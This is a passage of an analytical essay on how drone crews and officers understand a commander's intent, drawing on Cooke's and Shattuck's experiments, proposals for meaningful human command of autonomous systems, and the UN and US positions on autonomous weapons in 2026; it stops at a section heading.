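Cooke and colleagues also measured what team members understood about the task. They asked each person to rate how closely related the terms were in each of 55 pairs, such as altitude and zoom, and used the answers to draw a network of linked ideas. They then scored each network from zero to one on its similarity to a network based on the best performers in earlier studies. In the second experiment, people who worked in one room averaged 0.50, while separated people averaged 0.44. The people in one room also understood their teammates' jobs better, and their networks were more alike (0.41 against 0.33).

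When each team discussed the same pairs over the headsets and agreed on its answers, the difference disappeared. The teams in one room scored 0.61 and the separated teams 0.62. Separation seems to have left individuals with a poorer understanding of the task, which they could make up for by talking to one another. But in real operations, the people who most need to talk sometimes cannot, as at Uruzgan.

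Some of the differences in knowledge are probably due to chance, because the researchers tested dozens of measures and counted a result as significant if its p-value was below 0.10, twice the usual limit. They chose the higher limit to avoid missing anything interesting. The separated teams did better on one measure, agreement about which messages a team needed to exchange (p = 0.06).

*Using Team Communication to Understand Team Cognition* (Cooke, Gorman and colleagues, 2005), a later analysis of recordings from the two experiments, suggests how the separated teams kept up. It found that high-scoring teams settled into stable patterns of conversation. Separated teams and teams under heavy workload had patterns that varied more but adapted to circumstances.

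The laboratory also tested five teams whose members already had experience working together. Several learned the task faster than the students had. One of the best teams had spent a long time playing internet video games together, and another high-scoring team was made up of laboratory staff who knew how to exploit the scoring system. Five teams are too few to establish much, but the gamers' performance is an encouraging sign that people can learn to work together at a distance.

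### What the partitions left out

Cooke and colleagues concluded that separation does little harm to team performance, at least in tasks like theirs. They called this encouraging for the idea of fighting through a network of dispersed forces, but the limit to similar tasks deserves more weight than their optimism.

The two groups worked in fairly similar conditions. The teams that sat together also wore headsets and looked at screens, because real drone crews do so even when they sit side by side. This deliberate choice made the comparison fairer, but it meant that the experiment did not compare remote work with ordinary face-to-face conversation. In each separated team, two of the three people were still in the same room, separated by a partition.

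Everyone could also talk to everyone else by pressing a button, and the headsets normally worked. All three team members had the same goal and score, and a chance of the same $50 bonus. They belonged to one organisation for the day, had no superior with different aims, and finished every mission together. The divided crews at Uruzgan and Sangin had each of these advantages only in part or not at all.

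The experiments are therefore good evidence that separating teammates by walls need not ruin their work when communication is easy and the aim is clear. They do not test what happens when a remote crew must learn an unfamiliar commander's aim through several other people. If anything, they strengthen the suspicion that missing links did more damage than distance at Uruzgan and Sangin.

The sixth mission of the first experiment came closer to those conditions. The experimenters cut part of the intercom for five minutes, so the pilot could not hear the planner. The separated teams' lead fell from 40 points in the fifth mission to five in the sixth, then recovered to 35 in the seventh. Perhaps people in one room could still call across to one another. With ten teams in each group, the dip could also be chance, but it is what one would expect if sitting together were mainly useful as a backup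 way to communicate.

### Speaking and typing

At Sangin, an analyst's typed doubts never reached the pilot, and a spoken warning might have been harder to overlook. Cooke's laboratory compared speech and text in a later experiment with 20 teams, partly to prepare for replacing the pilot with a computer program. Half the teams talked over headsets and the other half sent only typed messages (Cooke and Myers, 2009, *Cognitive Coordination on the Network Centric Battlefield*). In both groups the pilot sat in a separate room, entered the building by a different door and did not meet the others until the end.

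Teams that talked had higher average scores than teams that typed in each of the first four missions, but the overall difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.46). Among sensor operators, however, those who could speak did clearly better than those who had to type (p = 0.006). Cooke and Myers do not establish why, but a sensor operator has to agree on height and speed with the pilot while the aircraft is approaching a target, so a slow exchange may mean a missed photograph.

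When the number of targets rose to 20, people who typed reported feeling more pressed for time than before, while people who talked reported feeling less so. Typing also seems to have made it harder to learn how the team worked. Between two tests, the typing teams became less accurate about which messages their own jobs required, while the talking teams stayed the same.

When a typed message arrived, a button lit up, and the recipient had to hold down a key to see it. Pilots took an average of about 7 seconds to open a message, planners 12 and sensor operators 13. With practice, the overall average fell from 14 seconds in the first mission to 9 in the fourth. Under the heavier workload, pilots opened messages sooner, while planners and sensor operators took longer.

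A message that waits 12 seconds is delayed at least six times as long as a command and its response are over the satellite link, according to Thirtyacre's figures. The effects also differ. Someone steering by video reacts to a picture that is already out of date and may correct an error that has since changed, while someone waiting for an answer can do other work but may have to make a decision before it arrives. The researchers in Cooke's experiments did not delay the pilot's controls, so the scores apply only to the second problem and cannot be used to predict how well a crew could land an aircraft by satellite.

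Even three typed messages in a row, each waiting 12 seconds, would add only 36 seconds of delay, so slow reading cannot by itself explain why the analyst's doubts at Sangin did not arrive within eight minutes.

The experiment also did not test how speech and text compete for a crew's attention, because each team used only one. A real Predator coordinator may have a typed message from an analyst on the screen while an urgent voice from the battlefield comes through the headset. A better test of the equipment the Air Force began installing after Uruzgan would give everyone a radio, let some analysts speak and make others type, and count how many warnings reached the person about to fire.

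### Sixteen officers and a plan that stopped working

Cooke's teams always knew their aim was to photograph the targets, and that aim never changed. Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer who became a professor at West Point, studied the harder case in which a plan fails and subordinates have to work out what their commander would now want. His subjects were ground officers and the commanders they served under, with no drones or distant crews, so his results are a useful check on the idea that people misunderstand intent because they are far apart.

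Four active battalions took part: two tank, one mechanised infantry and one ground cavalry. Each battalion commander received an order, based on a real training scenario, to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. The commander and staff had a week to write the battalion's own order, including a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had another week to write their orders and explain them to the battalion commander.

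Shattuck next wrote two surprise reports for each battalion. In one, something prevented the companies from carrying out their assigned tasks, although they could still achieve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, the companies had finished their tasks so easily that they had to decide what to do next. In both cases their instructions no longer helped, so they had to act on the commander's purpose, and the intent statements contained enough information for them to do so. A drone crew would face the same problem if it were watching a bridge and the convoy turned towards a ford.

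The battalion commanders said in advance how they expected each company commander to respond, then judged whether the actual responses matched. There were 32 episodes, two reports for each of 16 officers.

The battalion commanders counted 17 matches, or 53 per cent. Shattuck found problems with six of them:

- In three episodes, the company commander had misunderstood the available information and reached the expected decision by luck.
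- In three others, the decision differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because the general idea was right.

Removing all six leaves 11 matches, or 34 per cent.

The case for removing the lucky matches is strong if the aim is to measure understanding, because an officer who does the right thing for the wrong reason will probably do something else next time. The case for removing the loose matches is weaker, because a battalion commander who accepted a different decision may have been applying mission command properly. Keeping those three brings the total to 14, or 44 per cent. The 34 per cent figure therefore measures close agreement about what to do, which is a stricter test than whether the commander would accept the decision.

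All these percentages are uncertain. The 32 episodes were not independent, because each officer answered twice and the four officers in a battalion worked from the same order, so one badly written statement could have spoiled eight answers. Even if the episodes had been independent, the 95 per cent interval around 34 per cent would run from about 20 to 52 per cent.

If, for example, answers within a battalion had a correlation of 0.2, the 32 episodes would contain about as much information as 13 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 15 to 61 per cent. With the same correlation, the upper limit for the commanders' own count of 17 would be about 76 per cent, and even then about a quarter of the responses would have missed what the commander wanted.

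Shattuck's officers also had a week with the order, served in the same battalion as its author and had explained their plans to the author. A mission crew in Nevada may have a shift briefing and a few lines of chat. If intent is often misunderstood under Shattuck's conditions, distance cannot be the whole cause when it is misunderstood between continents. His study has no distant group, however, so it does not show how much worse the problem would have been if the company commanders had worked from another country.

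### What the successful officers did

The company commanders who matched their superior's intent first established where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the battalion's procedures and intent statement, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting.

Those who failed generally did not refer to the intent statement at all. Some of the apparent misreading was therefore closer to not reading. Others failed for different reasons:

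- Some made tactical errors, including one who decided to move his company although it did not have time to get into position before the enemy attacked.
- A few would not act until they had more information.
- Some received news about the enemy and did not take it into account.
- Some stuck to their assigned task when an event elsewhere on the battlefield had put the larger aim in danger.
- In some cases, the two commanders disagreed about what a standard military term meant, such as "delay".

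This mixture complicates the main result. An officer who understands exactly what the commander wants but misjudges the time needed to move has a tactical problem that a clearer statement of intent would not solve. The study measured whether the whole process, from writing the statement to acting on it, produced the expected decision.

Distance should also affect some reasons for failure more than others. A crew in Nevada can reread two sentences of intent as easily as a crew beside the runway, but it may find it harder to learn where everybody is or to coordinate with a neighbouring unit whose telephone number it does not have. Disagreements about terms should be more likely when people come from different services, wherever they work.

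Shattuck found no sign that company commanders did better if they had served longer under their battalion commander. Their time under that commander ranged from one week to 21 months. The finding counts against the argument that crews learn how a commander thinks by living with the unit. But sixteen officers are too few to rule out a benefit, and officers who share a base for months may spend little of that time discussing decisions.

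Air Force doctrine recommends the back-brief for catching misunderstandings. A back-brief can confirm that a subordinate understands the plan, but it may not reveal what the subordinate will do when the plan fails, unless the commander asks. Every company commander in Shattuck's study had explained his orders to the battalion commander before the surprise reports arrived, and many still gave unexpected answers.

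### Statements that say too much

When subordinates misread a commander's intent, the commander's writing is often at fault. The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 intent statements, which ranged from 21 to 484 words, with most between 76 and 200. Many did not follow the Army's guidance on what to include.

A long statement of intent can give subordinates less freedom than a short one. One brigade commander at the Army's training centre in California was proud of his clear, correct statements of intent, but one consisted mostly of instructions telling particular units where to go, whom to block and when to attack. A subordinate who could not carry out those instructions also failed to fulfil the intent, which defeated the purpose of stating one. When a battalion commander later asked what mattered, the brigade commander told him in a few words that another task force could not get through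 unless the battalion did its job. Shattuck thought this frustrated reply was the better statement of intent.

Too little instruction also causes problems. In Israel's Sinai campaign of 1956, General Moshe Dayan gave his brigades a destination and a deadline and let them decide the rest. At one point a brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Its commander presumably knew that the army had to reach the Suez Canal, but nobody had arranged for the brigades to help one another.

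The wording of an intent statement can also affect a dispersed team. In *Commander's Intent and Distributed Collaborating Teams*, researchers gave teams playing a computer game one of two statements. One expressed the goal authoritatively, which the researchers expected would make it easier to remember and help team members form a common picture of the task. Teams given that statement scored significantly better on measures of teamwork, though Cooke's first experiment showed that better teamwork does not guarantee better results. The intent study compared only the two statements, so it did not measure how much the teams lost by being dispersed. It still suggests that a commander who cannot move a crew closer can help it by wording the intent statement better.

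### Rehearsing surprises

Shattuck turned his experiment into a training method. It needs only a real order, a video camera, a recorder, a television and an executive officer, the commander's second-in-command, to run it:

1. The commander issues an order, and the subordinates write their own orders and explain them to the commander.
2. The executive officer writes three to five reports of unexpected events. Each one makes the assigned task impossible or finishes it early, but leaves the commander's intent valid.
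3. The commander reasons aloud on camera about what each subordinate should do.
4. Each subordinate responds to the same reports on camera, also reasoning aloud.
5. They watch the recordings together, and the executive officer helps them find out why their answers differ.

The last step is the most important because a subordinate may choose the right action by luck, as three of Shattuck's officers did, and only the reasoning will reveal that. The recordings can also show that two people use the same word differently, that one of them cannot bear to act without more information, or that the commander never mentioned something he considered obvious.

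All four battalion commanders said they had learned a great deal from the exercise, but Shattuck did not retest the company commanders to see whether they had improved. He advised commanders to show subordinates how they think from their first day in charge, by explaining their decisions and talking to them often, formally and informally. He found no sign that long service together was enough, so any benefit would have to come from the explaining.

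A later team, Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), tested a simpler version in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*. They distinguish explicit intent, which a commander writes down, from implicit intent, the expectations and limits that the commander leaves unsaid. Their method fits on a folding card that soldiers can carry in a trouser pocket. A leader describes a situation, asks "what if" questions, listens to the subordinates' answers and reasons, and explains how his or her own answers differ.

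In one experiment, 166 soldiers in 49 teams discussed one tactical and one social situation for 45 to 75 minutes. Afterwards, the subordinates' questionnaire answers were closer to their leader's, and the teams reported feeling more united. Seventy per cent of participants said they had learned something about the leader's intent.

The test had no comparison group, so people may have agreed more just because they had spent an hour talking or had seen the questionnaire before. Many of the teams were temporary, with leaders the researchers had chosen at random, which left plenty of room for improvement. Orvis and colleagues measured agreement with a questionnaire, whereas Shattuck asked for decisions when a plan had gone wrong.

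Because the teams were temporary, the result is more relevant to drone crews, who often work for a ground commander they have never met. If an hour's conversation brings strangers' answers closer to a leader's, a crew in Nevada could have the same conversation by video. Shattuck's method would also work at a distance, since participants record their answers separately.

A ground commander preparing an operation cannot spend an hour on this method with every shift of every crew that might appear overhead, and a crew may be supporting someone else within days. The method suits crews that support the same unit for months. For other crews, the commander could record answers once to questions about a few likely surprises, such as a convoy changing its route or children appearing near a target. Each new shift could then answer the same questions before watching the recording.

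## Proposals for giving a commander's intent to autonomous systems

A crew that loses contact with the ground commander can still guess what to do from the briefing, but an aircraft cut off from its crew has only its stored instructions. Nothing on board the Reaper that crashed in May 2017 checked its outdated emergency route against the purpose of getting home.

Designers could store the plan's purpose along with the plan, and let software find another way to achieve that purpose if the plan fails. The commander would then have to state the intent in advance, for a situation nobody has seen yet, and the system may receive answers to its queries late or not at all.

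The state of the link matters more here than the commander's distance. A drone one valley away is as isolated as one on another continent if its link is jammed. A missile-defence system may react too fast for even an operator standing beside it to follow. In both cases the machine depends on instructions people gave it earlier.

### Control or command?

The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of the worry that autonomous weapons might roam a wide area for long periods with nobody supervising them. It has no agreed definition. Hepworth and colleagues, drawing on earlier reviews, list four elements that most versions share:

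- Operators have the training and information to make informed decisions about using the system.
- They can change its settings, switch it off or stop an attack, and have enough time to do so.
- Designers have tested it until its behaviour is predictable and reliable.
- Somebody is accountable at every stage, from design to retirement.

Hepworth and colleagues object mainly to the demand that people be able to intervene. Constant oversight needs a constant link, which an enemy can jam, and waiting for a human slows the machine down. They also find it paradoxical to build an autonomous system and then restrict its autonomy. They propose "meaningful human command", which extends mission command to machines. The commander remains responsible, and the machine works out how to carry out the mission within limits the commander sets.

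The two ideas have much in common. Training, testing and accountability can all be in place before the machine sets off, and Hepworth and colleagues want them too. They also accept that control need not mean steering by remote. The remaining question is whether a person must be able to step in while the machine is acting. Many people would say this is unnecessary for a vehicle carrying supplies, but the International Committee of the Red Cross says it is necessary for a weapon that selects its own targets. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

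### Which principles of mission command can a machine meet?

Hepworth and colleagues pick out six principles that recur in Western doctrine on mission command. Robert Bunker had already rated machines against them in a 2020 paper for the Association of the United States Army, and Hepworth and colleagues raise four of his ratings:

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
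| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, in the sense of a working model |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

A commander and a machine cannot have mutual trust, because a machine cannot trust anybody. But a commander can gain confidence in a machine that performs reliably, and Hepworth and colleagues think this one-way confidence may be enough for some missions. This confidence can also be misplaced. They imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its algorithm. The soldiers could easily mistake this for affection and start treating the vehicle like the platoon's dog.

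The paper argues that a machine can share an understanding of the mission by holding a working model of it, including its aims and limits. Yet it also concedes that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined", since researchers have only measured how well people understand machines. That concession is hard to reconcile with a plain "yes" to whether machines can share understanding.

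Commander's intent gives the software objectives to pursue and boundaries to stay within. Bunker doubted that this would work dependably because battle is so uncertain, and a better design does not remove that uncertainty.

The case for mission orders is stronger. A car's navigation system already accepts a destination and an instruction to avoid motorways, then works out the route. Broad missions are harder because they include unstated tasks.

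Disciplined initiative means acting independently within the commander's intent. A machine could do this by combining permitted actions in a sequence nobody had programmed for that situation.

Both papers argue that machines can accept risk because they are good at calculating it. But calculating a risk is different from accepting it, since a machine has nothing to lose and somebody else will have to answer for the result.

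The higher ratings rest largely on a fictional story in which the vehicle has already been through months of training and certification. The story illustrates what Hepworth and colleagues mean by "yes", but it is not evidence that any existing machine deserves the rating.

### A wounded soldier and a fallen tree

In the story, a soldier needs urgent surgery, but anti-aircraft weapons make it too dangerous to send an aircraft, so the commander decides to use an unmanned ground vehicle. The vehicle proposes a fast route over open ground, a slower one partly under trees and a well-hidden one over steep terrain. The commander chooses the second route and gives the order aloud. The vehicle is to put concealment before speed, report if its exposure rises above normal limits, and notify the commander with a recommendation if a deviation adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time. It confirms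 the order in a back-brief.

The trail is dusty, so the vehicle slows down to stay hidden, which adds 2 to 3 per cent. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle messages the commander, but the message does not get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

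On an hour's journey, 5 per cent is three minutes and 7 per cent is just over four, so few people would blame the vehicle. But if the commander had set the limit because friendly artillery was about to shell the area, the same software, following the same order, could have driven the soldier into the barrage. The order did not give the reason for the limit or make clear whether the vehicle could exceed it when nobody answered. A human driver might have missed this too, but could have asked at the briefing.

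A real vehicle would need the order in a form that software can process. Hepworth and colleagues describe an encoding with four parts, which the story can illustrate:

- Atomic actions are the smallest things the vehicle may do, such as turning, stopping or sending a message.
- Higher-order activities combine them, as in driving round an obstacle.
- Constraints restrict the choice, like the instruction to stay hidden.
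- The commander's intent supplies the goal, a living soldier in surgical care.

They suggest building this on Onto4MAT, an ontology that Hepworth helped to develop. An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines things and the relations between them, so that people and programs use "casualty" or "route" in the same sense. This one would also represent who may decide what, and the justification for each decision. The vehicle could then assemble a plan that nobody had written, but only from the encoded actions, limits and goals, so it would not account for anything the commander forgot to include.

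### The drone at the bridge

An omission can matter a great deal even when no weapons are involved. In this variation on the earlier bridge example, the convoy is hostile and the drone is unarmed and autonomous. It is ordered to watch a bridge until dawn, so that soldiers at a nearby post get warning when the convoy crosses the river. At three in the morning the convoy turns towards a ford eight kilometres upstream. The drone reports the turn, but the soldiers still need to know where and when the convoy crosses. Jamming stops them from sending the drone new orders, but its own messages get through.

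The drone can stay at the bridge, fly to the ford or wait halfway, where it sees both crossings poorly. Suppose it has a 95 per cent chance of spotting the convoy from directly above a crossing and a 60 per cent chance from halfway. The drone estimates a 90 per cent chance that the convoy will use the ford and a 10 per cent chance that it will return to the bridge.

Staying is best if only the literal task of watching the bridge matters. But the purpose is to give a warning wherever the convoy crosses, and flying to the ford does this 85.5 per cent of the time (0.90 × 0.95), compared with 9.5 per cent for staying.

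If there is also a field hospital on the road just beyond the bridge, a convoy crossing there would reach it in ten minutes, but one crossing at the ford would need two hours. Everyone at the post knows this, so nobody put it in the order. If missing the convoy at the ford counts as one unit of harm, missing it at the bridge might count as 10 or 20. At 20, the expected harm from staying is 0.9 for the ford plus 0.1 × 0.05 × 20 for the bridge, or 1.00.

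| Action | Literal task: chance of seeing a bridge crossing | Purpose: chance of a warning | Expected harm if missing the bridge crossing is 10 times worse | Expected harm if it is 20 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the bridge | 95% | 9.5% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Wait halfway | 60% | 60% | 0.76 | 1.16 |
| Fly to the ford | 0% | 85.5% | 1.05 | 2.05 |

When the calculation includes the hospital, the drone should wait halfway if missing a bridge crossing is between about 5 and 15 times worse, and stay put if it is more than about 15 times worse. A drone that pursued the stated purpose would leave the hospital exposed, while one that obeyed the order literally might protect it by accident.

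The best choice also depends on the drone's estimate of how likely the convoy is to use the ford. If that chance were 60 per cent instead of 90, waiting halfway would give a warning slightly more often than flying to the ford, even if there were no hospital.

Software can do this arithmetic instantly, but the commander has to supply the weights. A system that could read a map might identify the hospital, but it would still have to guess how much risk to the patients the commander would accept.

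### Deciding before the mission

One way to uncover such priorities is to work through the surprises beforehand. Devitt (2023), in an earlier chapter also titled *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders write their decisions in an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directive in which patients record the treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

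The directive is for times when people cannot usefully intervene. There may be too many machines to follow at once, or the machines may act too fast, or so slowly that people stop paying attention, as with a vessel crossing an empty ocean.

Before the mission, the commander simulates scenarios with lawyers, technical specialists and experienced operators. They slow down a fast system to examine each decision, and speed up a slow one. If they simulated the night at the bridge, someone would probably mention the hospital.

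The directive would describe the machine, the conditions in which it is reliable, and the missions and settings that the commander authorises. It would set out the legal obligations, safety procedures, and the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk. It would also cover the recovery of a damaged machine and the records needed for later review. Another entry would distinguish the manufacturer's responsibility for the functions it designed from the commander's responsibility for the behaviour he or she authorised.

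Each country would settle the details. In Devitt's outline, the commander who prepares and signs the directive needs to know the machine intimately. More senior commanders need to understand its main decision points, and perhaps should accept ultimate responsibility for its use.

A commander's signature makes them morally responsible only if they are free to refuse, know enough to foresee the likely consequences, and are capable of making the judgement. Partial or misleading information weakens their responsibility, just as it can invalidate a patient's directive. For legal responsibility, Devitt relies on work by the lawyer Rain Liivoja and colleagues, who require that an identifiable person direct the machine's activities and be accountable for them. On this account, that person remains responsible even if they are far away and gave the instructions long before.

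At the fallen tree, Devitt's machine could take the detour only if its directive allowed for a lost connection, because it cannot depart from the actions the directive authorises, whereas Hepworth and colleagues let their vehicle relax a limit to serve the larger purpose. A directive is easier to check afterwards but less helpful when something unexpected happens. Devitt acknowledges the danger of rigid plans, citing the Falklands battle of Goose Green, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British.

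### Stale orders, conflicting limits and unforeseen behaviour

A machine can have a working model of the commander's intent without understanding it, and the difference may show only in a new situation. Devitt imagines a sensor that reports an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence when it is looking at cardboard cut-outs of wheels. The figure reflects how well the image fits the sensor's training, and an enemy can exploit the differences between its training and the real world.

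A supporter could reply that the commander needs the right action, however the machine arrives at it, and that human subordinates are unreliable too. In Shattuck's experiment with sixteen company commanders, only 34 per cent of their responses closely matched their superior's intent. This is a good answer to anyone who demands perfection from machines. But drones running the same software may all make the same mistake at once, while officers' mistakes vary.

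Intent also goes out of date. The best evidence for this objection is Devitt's observation that care directives have often failed to improve the outcomes that matter. Illness changes quickly, and patients cannot foresee every choice. Devitt replies that a machine's functions can be narrower than a patient's decisions, and that commanders could plan adequately for some of those functions. That seems reasonable for a robot searching a tunnel for trapped miners. But a relative or doctor can interpret a patient's directive at the bedside, and an isolated drone has no one to do this. It would help to give the intent an expiry time. After an hour without contact, for example, the drone would fly to a place where the link worked, though the commander would lose surveillance in the meantime.

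Limits can also conflict. A commander can rank them and state which ones the machine may break if nobody answers. But a ranking would not have been enough at the bridge, where the right choice depended on how much more the hospital mattered. An absolute rule can also exclude the best option, such as when the ford lies under airspace reserved for another aircraft.

A better back-brief would expose some of these problems. The vehicle in the story only repeated its mission, route and main limits. The commander could instead ask what it would do if the convoy turned, the link failed or two limits conflicted, and correct any bad answers before launch. This is similar to Shattuck's method for training officers. It would take little effort, though it would not cover every surprise.

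The hardest objection is that there may be nobody to blame for behaviour that nobody foresaw, if people are morally responsible only for what they could reasonably have foreseen. Devitt admits that a directive may not fully explain such behaviour. Hepworth and colleagues argue that people remain responsible because they always make the decisions that lead to a machine's deployment.

These positions are compatible, because a commander can be answerable for sending a poorly tested machine into a crowded town without being to blame for everything it does there. Legal responsibility must still fall on a person or a state. Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, told Reuters that some countries want new rules because existing law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines, according to ThePrint.

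The person blamed for an autonomous system's actions may have had little control over them. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. A commander who expects to be blamed in this way has reason to set narrow limits and demand constant reports, as generals may do with crews they cannot discipline. The machine would then have little of the freedom that meaningful human command is supposed to give it. Devitt's division of responsibility between manufacturer and commander could reduce the pressure to impose such controls, if investigators respected it.

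### The UN and US positions in 2026

The UN expert group (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and takes decisions by consensus. The group has moved away from the phrase "meaningful human control", and its December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes how the chair then moved this idea from the part about existing law to the part about obligations specific to autonomous weapons. According to *Box V* (2026), a statement by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, the March draft also recognised that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

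The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The following week, In den Bosch presented it to governments in a session recorded in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report requires "control and human judgment" and calls for people to be able to understand a system's anticipated effects in different circumstances. The second condition will be hard to meet when a machine devises its own plans.

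Governments already disagree about what the wording requires. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier version but accepted the new one because it makes clear that humans exercise the control. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey says that the text should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control". On this reading, a state could comply through the kind of command that Hepworth and colleagues propose. Russia wants each state to choose its own methods of control. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

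None of this is binding. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" when the convention's members met in November. The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts have 2027 and 2028 to do this, and that governments will then decide whether the result should be binding. The United States favoured voluntary norms. The Red Cross renewed its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

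The US Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* sets out American policy. The 2023 version was issued on 25 January, according to The Cove, an Australian Army forum. It requires designers to make sure that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever a weapon uses force. A Congressional Research Service primer from March 2026 quotes an official explanation that "appropriate" is "a flexible term". The Pentagon was partway through a 90-day review of the directive in July 2026, so the wording may have changed since.

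*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a commander who sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive leaves unclear whether the commander's approval covers a search for individual tanks, and whether the commander would be responsible if the swarm then broke the law. As in the bridge problem, the situation the commander had in mind no longer exists.

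Congress may make the requirement more specific. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would require human supervision, a way to intervene or end the action, fail-safe manual control, and records of how the system selected its targets (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Advance control directives also require good records. The requirement for a way to intervene is closer to meaningful human control, and a weapon that had lost its communications link might not meet it.

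The US directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it would not cover the drone at the bridge. The UN talks concern only weapons. Yet a mistaken warning from an unarmed drone could contribute to a wrongful attack, as the Predator crew's reports did at Uruzgan.

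## Tests of machines that carry out orders

Hepworth and Devitt were mostly writing about machines that do not exist yet. Researchers and armed forces have tested simpler ones, but carrying out an order takes several abilities, and success at one says little about the others. In a Pentagon contest that began in January 2026, one sample order tells a group of drones to hold their position, save their batteries and "wait for further tasking unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". To carry it out well, the software would need to do three things:

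- Parse the order. It has to find Line Bravo on its map and recognise that "unless" cancels the waiting.
- Plan within the order's limits. It has to choose positions from which the drones can watch the line without draining their batteries.
- Depart from the task when that serves the purpose. Suppose the line protects a camp, and an enemy column drives round the end of it. No threat has crossed the line, so the literal order is to keep waiting.

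### A software pilot in the simulated crew

Nancy Cooke's laboratory, which had compared separated drone crews with crews in one room, later gave the pilot's job to a program. In *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) compared 30 teams. In every team, students planned the route and worked the camera. The pilot was another student in ten teams, the program in ten, and a trained experimenter in the other ten. The experimenter followed a script to request information and pass it on at the right moment.

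Each team flew five missions of up to 40 minutes, with 11 or 12 targets to photograph, and communicated only by typed messages. Air Force researchers had written the program long before today's large language models. It ran on a model of human memory and attention, with about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. The averages were:

| Measure | Student pilot | Software pilot | Trained experimenter |
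|---|---|---|---|
| Team score (starting from 1,000) | 249 | 293 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (starting from 1,000) | 765 | 608 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 866 | 820 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.26 | 2.25 | 3.17 |
| Status updates to teammates | 19.3 | 14.9 | 25.5 |

Cooke and colleagues concluded that the teams with the software performed as well as the all-student teams. The software teams scored 44 points higher, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.178). The published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 22 points worse to 111 points better, so the software probably did not lower team scores by much.

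But the program's average scores leave out its worst failures. In four of its 50 missions, it stopped interacting with its teammates, even when they sent it clear, timely messages. The researchers treated the scores from those missions as missing and replaced them with statistical estimates. That is reasonable for judging how well the program worked when it was running, but a commander would count a mission with an unresponsive pilot as a failure.

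The program also flew worse than the students, and its scores varied three times as widely. In 120 practice runs with simple software agents as partners, it had scored 889, well above the average student. With human partners, its score was almost a third lower, so the practice runs were a poor guide to how it would perform in a human team.

The experiment tested parsing only on orders that people had worded to suit the machine. The researchers gave participants model messages in full sentences, such as "The next waypoint is TKE. It is a target." They advised against abbreviations, warned that a misspelt place name might confuse the pilot, and asked for everything about a waypoint in one message. The analyst at Sangin, who typed in clipped abbreviations, would have had to learn a new way of writing.

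### Information that nobody asked for

Good teammates offer information before anyone requests it. The teams with the software gave the fewest status updates and had to repeat their requests most often. In the all-student teams, questions about teammates' status fell from an average of 14.2 in the first mission to 7.4 in the last, which suggests that people had learned what the others would need. In the software teams, the average hardly changed, going from 5.5 to 5.8.

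Cooke and colleagues describe the software teams as "pulling" (requesting) information more than "pushing" (volunteering) it. Their figures support this only partly, since these teams also asked the fewest questions. The teams seem to have both requested and volunteered less information than the others. At Uruzgan, somebody needed to pass on the analyst's warning about flanking without being asked. A program that is weak at volunteering information could parse every order correctly and still leave the ground commander uninformed.

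The trained experimenters' teams did better, scoring 149 points more than the all-student teams. Their odds of dealing with an unexpected event, such as a new target, were about four times those of the student teams and seven times those of the software teams. The experimenters followed a script of well-timed questions, but they also knew the task better, so the script alone does not explain their advantage. Software could follow such a script, however, and the researchers suggested using an expert program in this way to train human teams.

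People's beliefs about a machine also affect how they work with it. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, every pilot was human, but the researchers told half the teams that theirs was a program. Those teams made more suggestions to the pilot, liked the pilot more and, in later missions, found the work less demanding. Differences between teams with human pilots and teams with software pilots may therefore come partly from what people expect. In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate* (2021), Bhatti, Demir and colleagues had a person play the AI to study how volunteered information related to trust. This method lets researchers control what the supposed machine volunteers, but it tests people's reactions rather than a machine's ability.

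### A contest for commanding swarms

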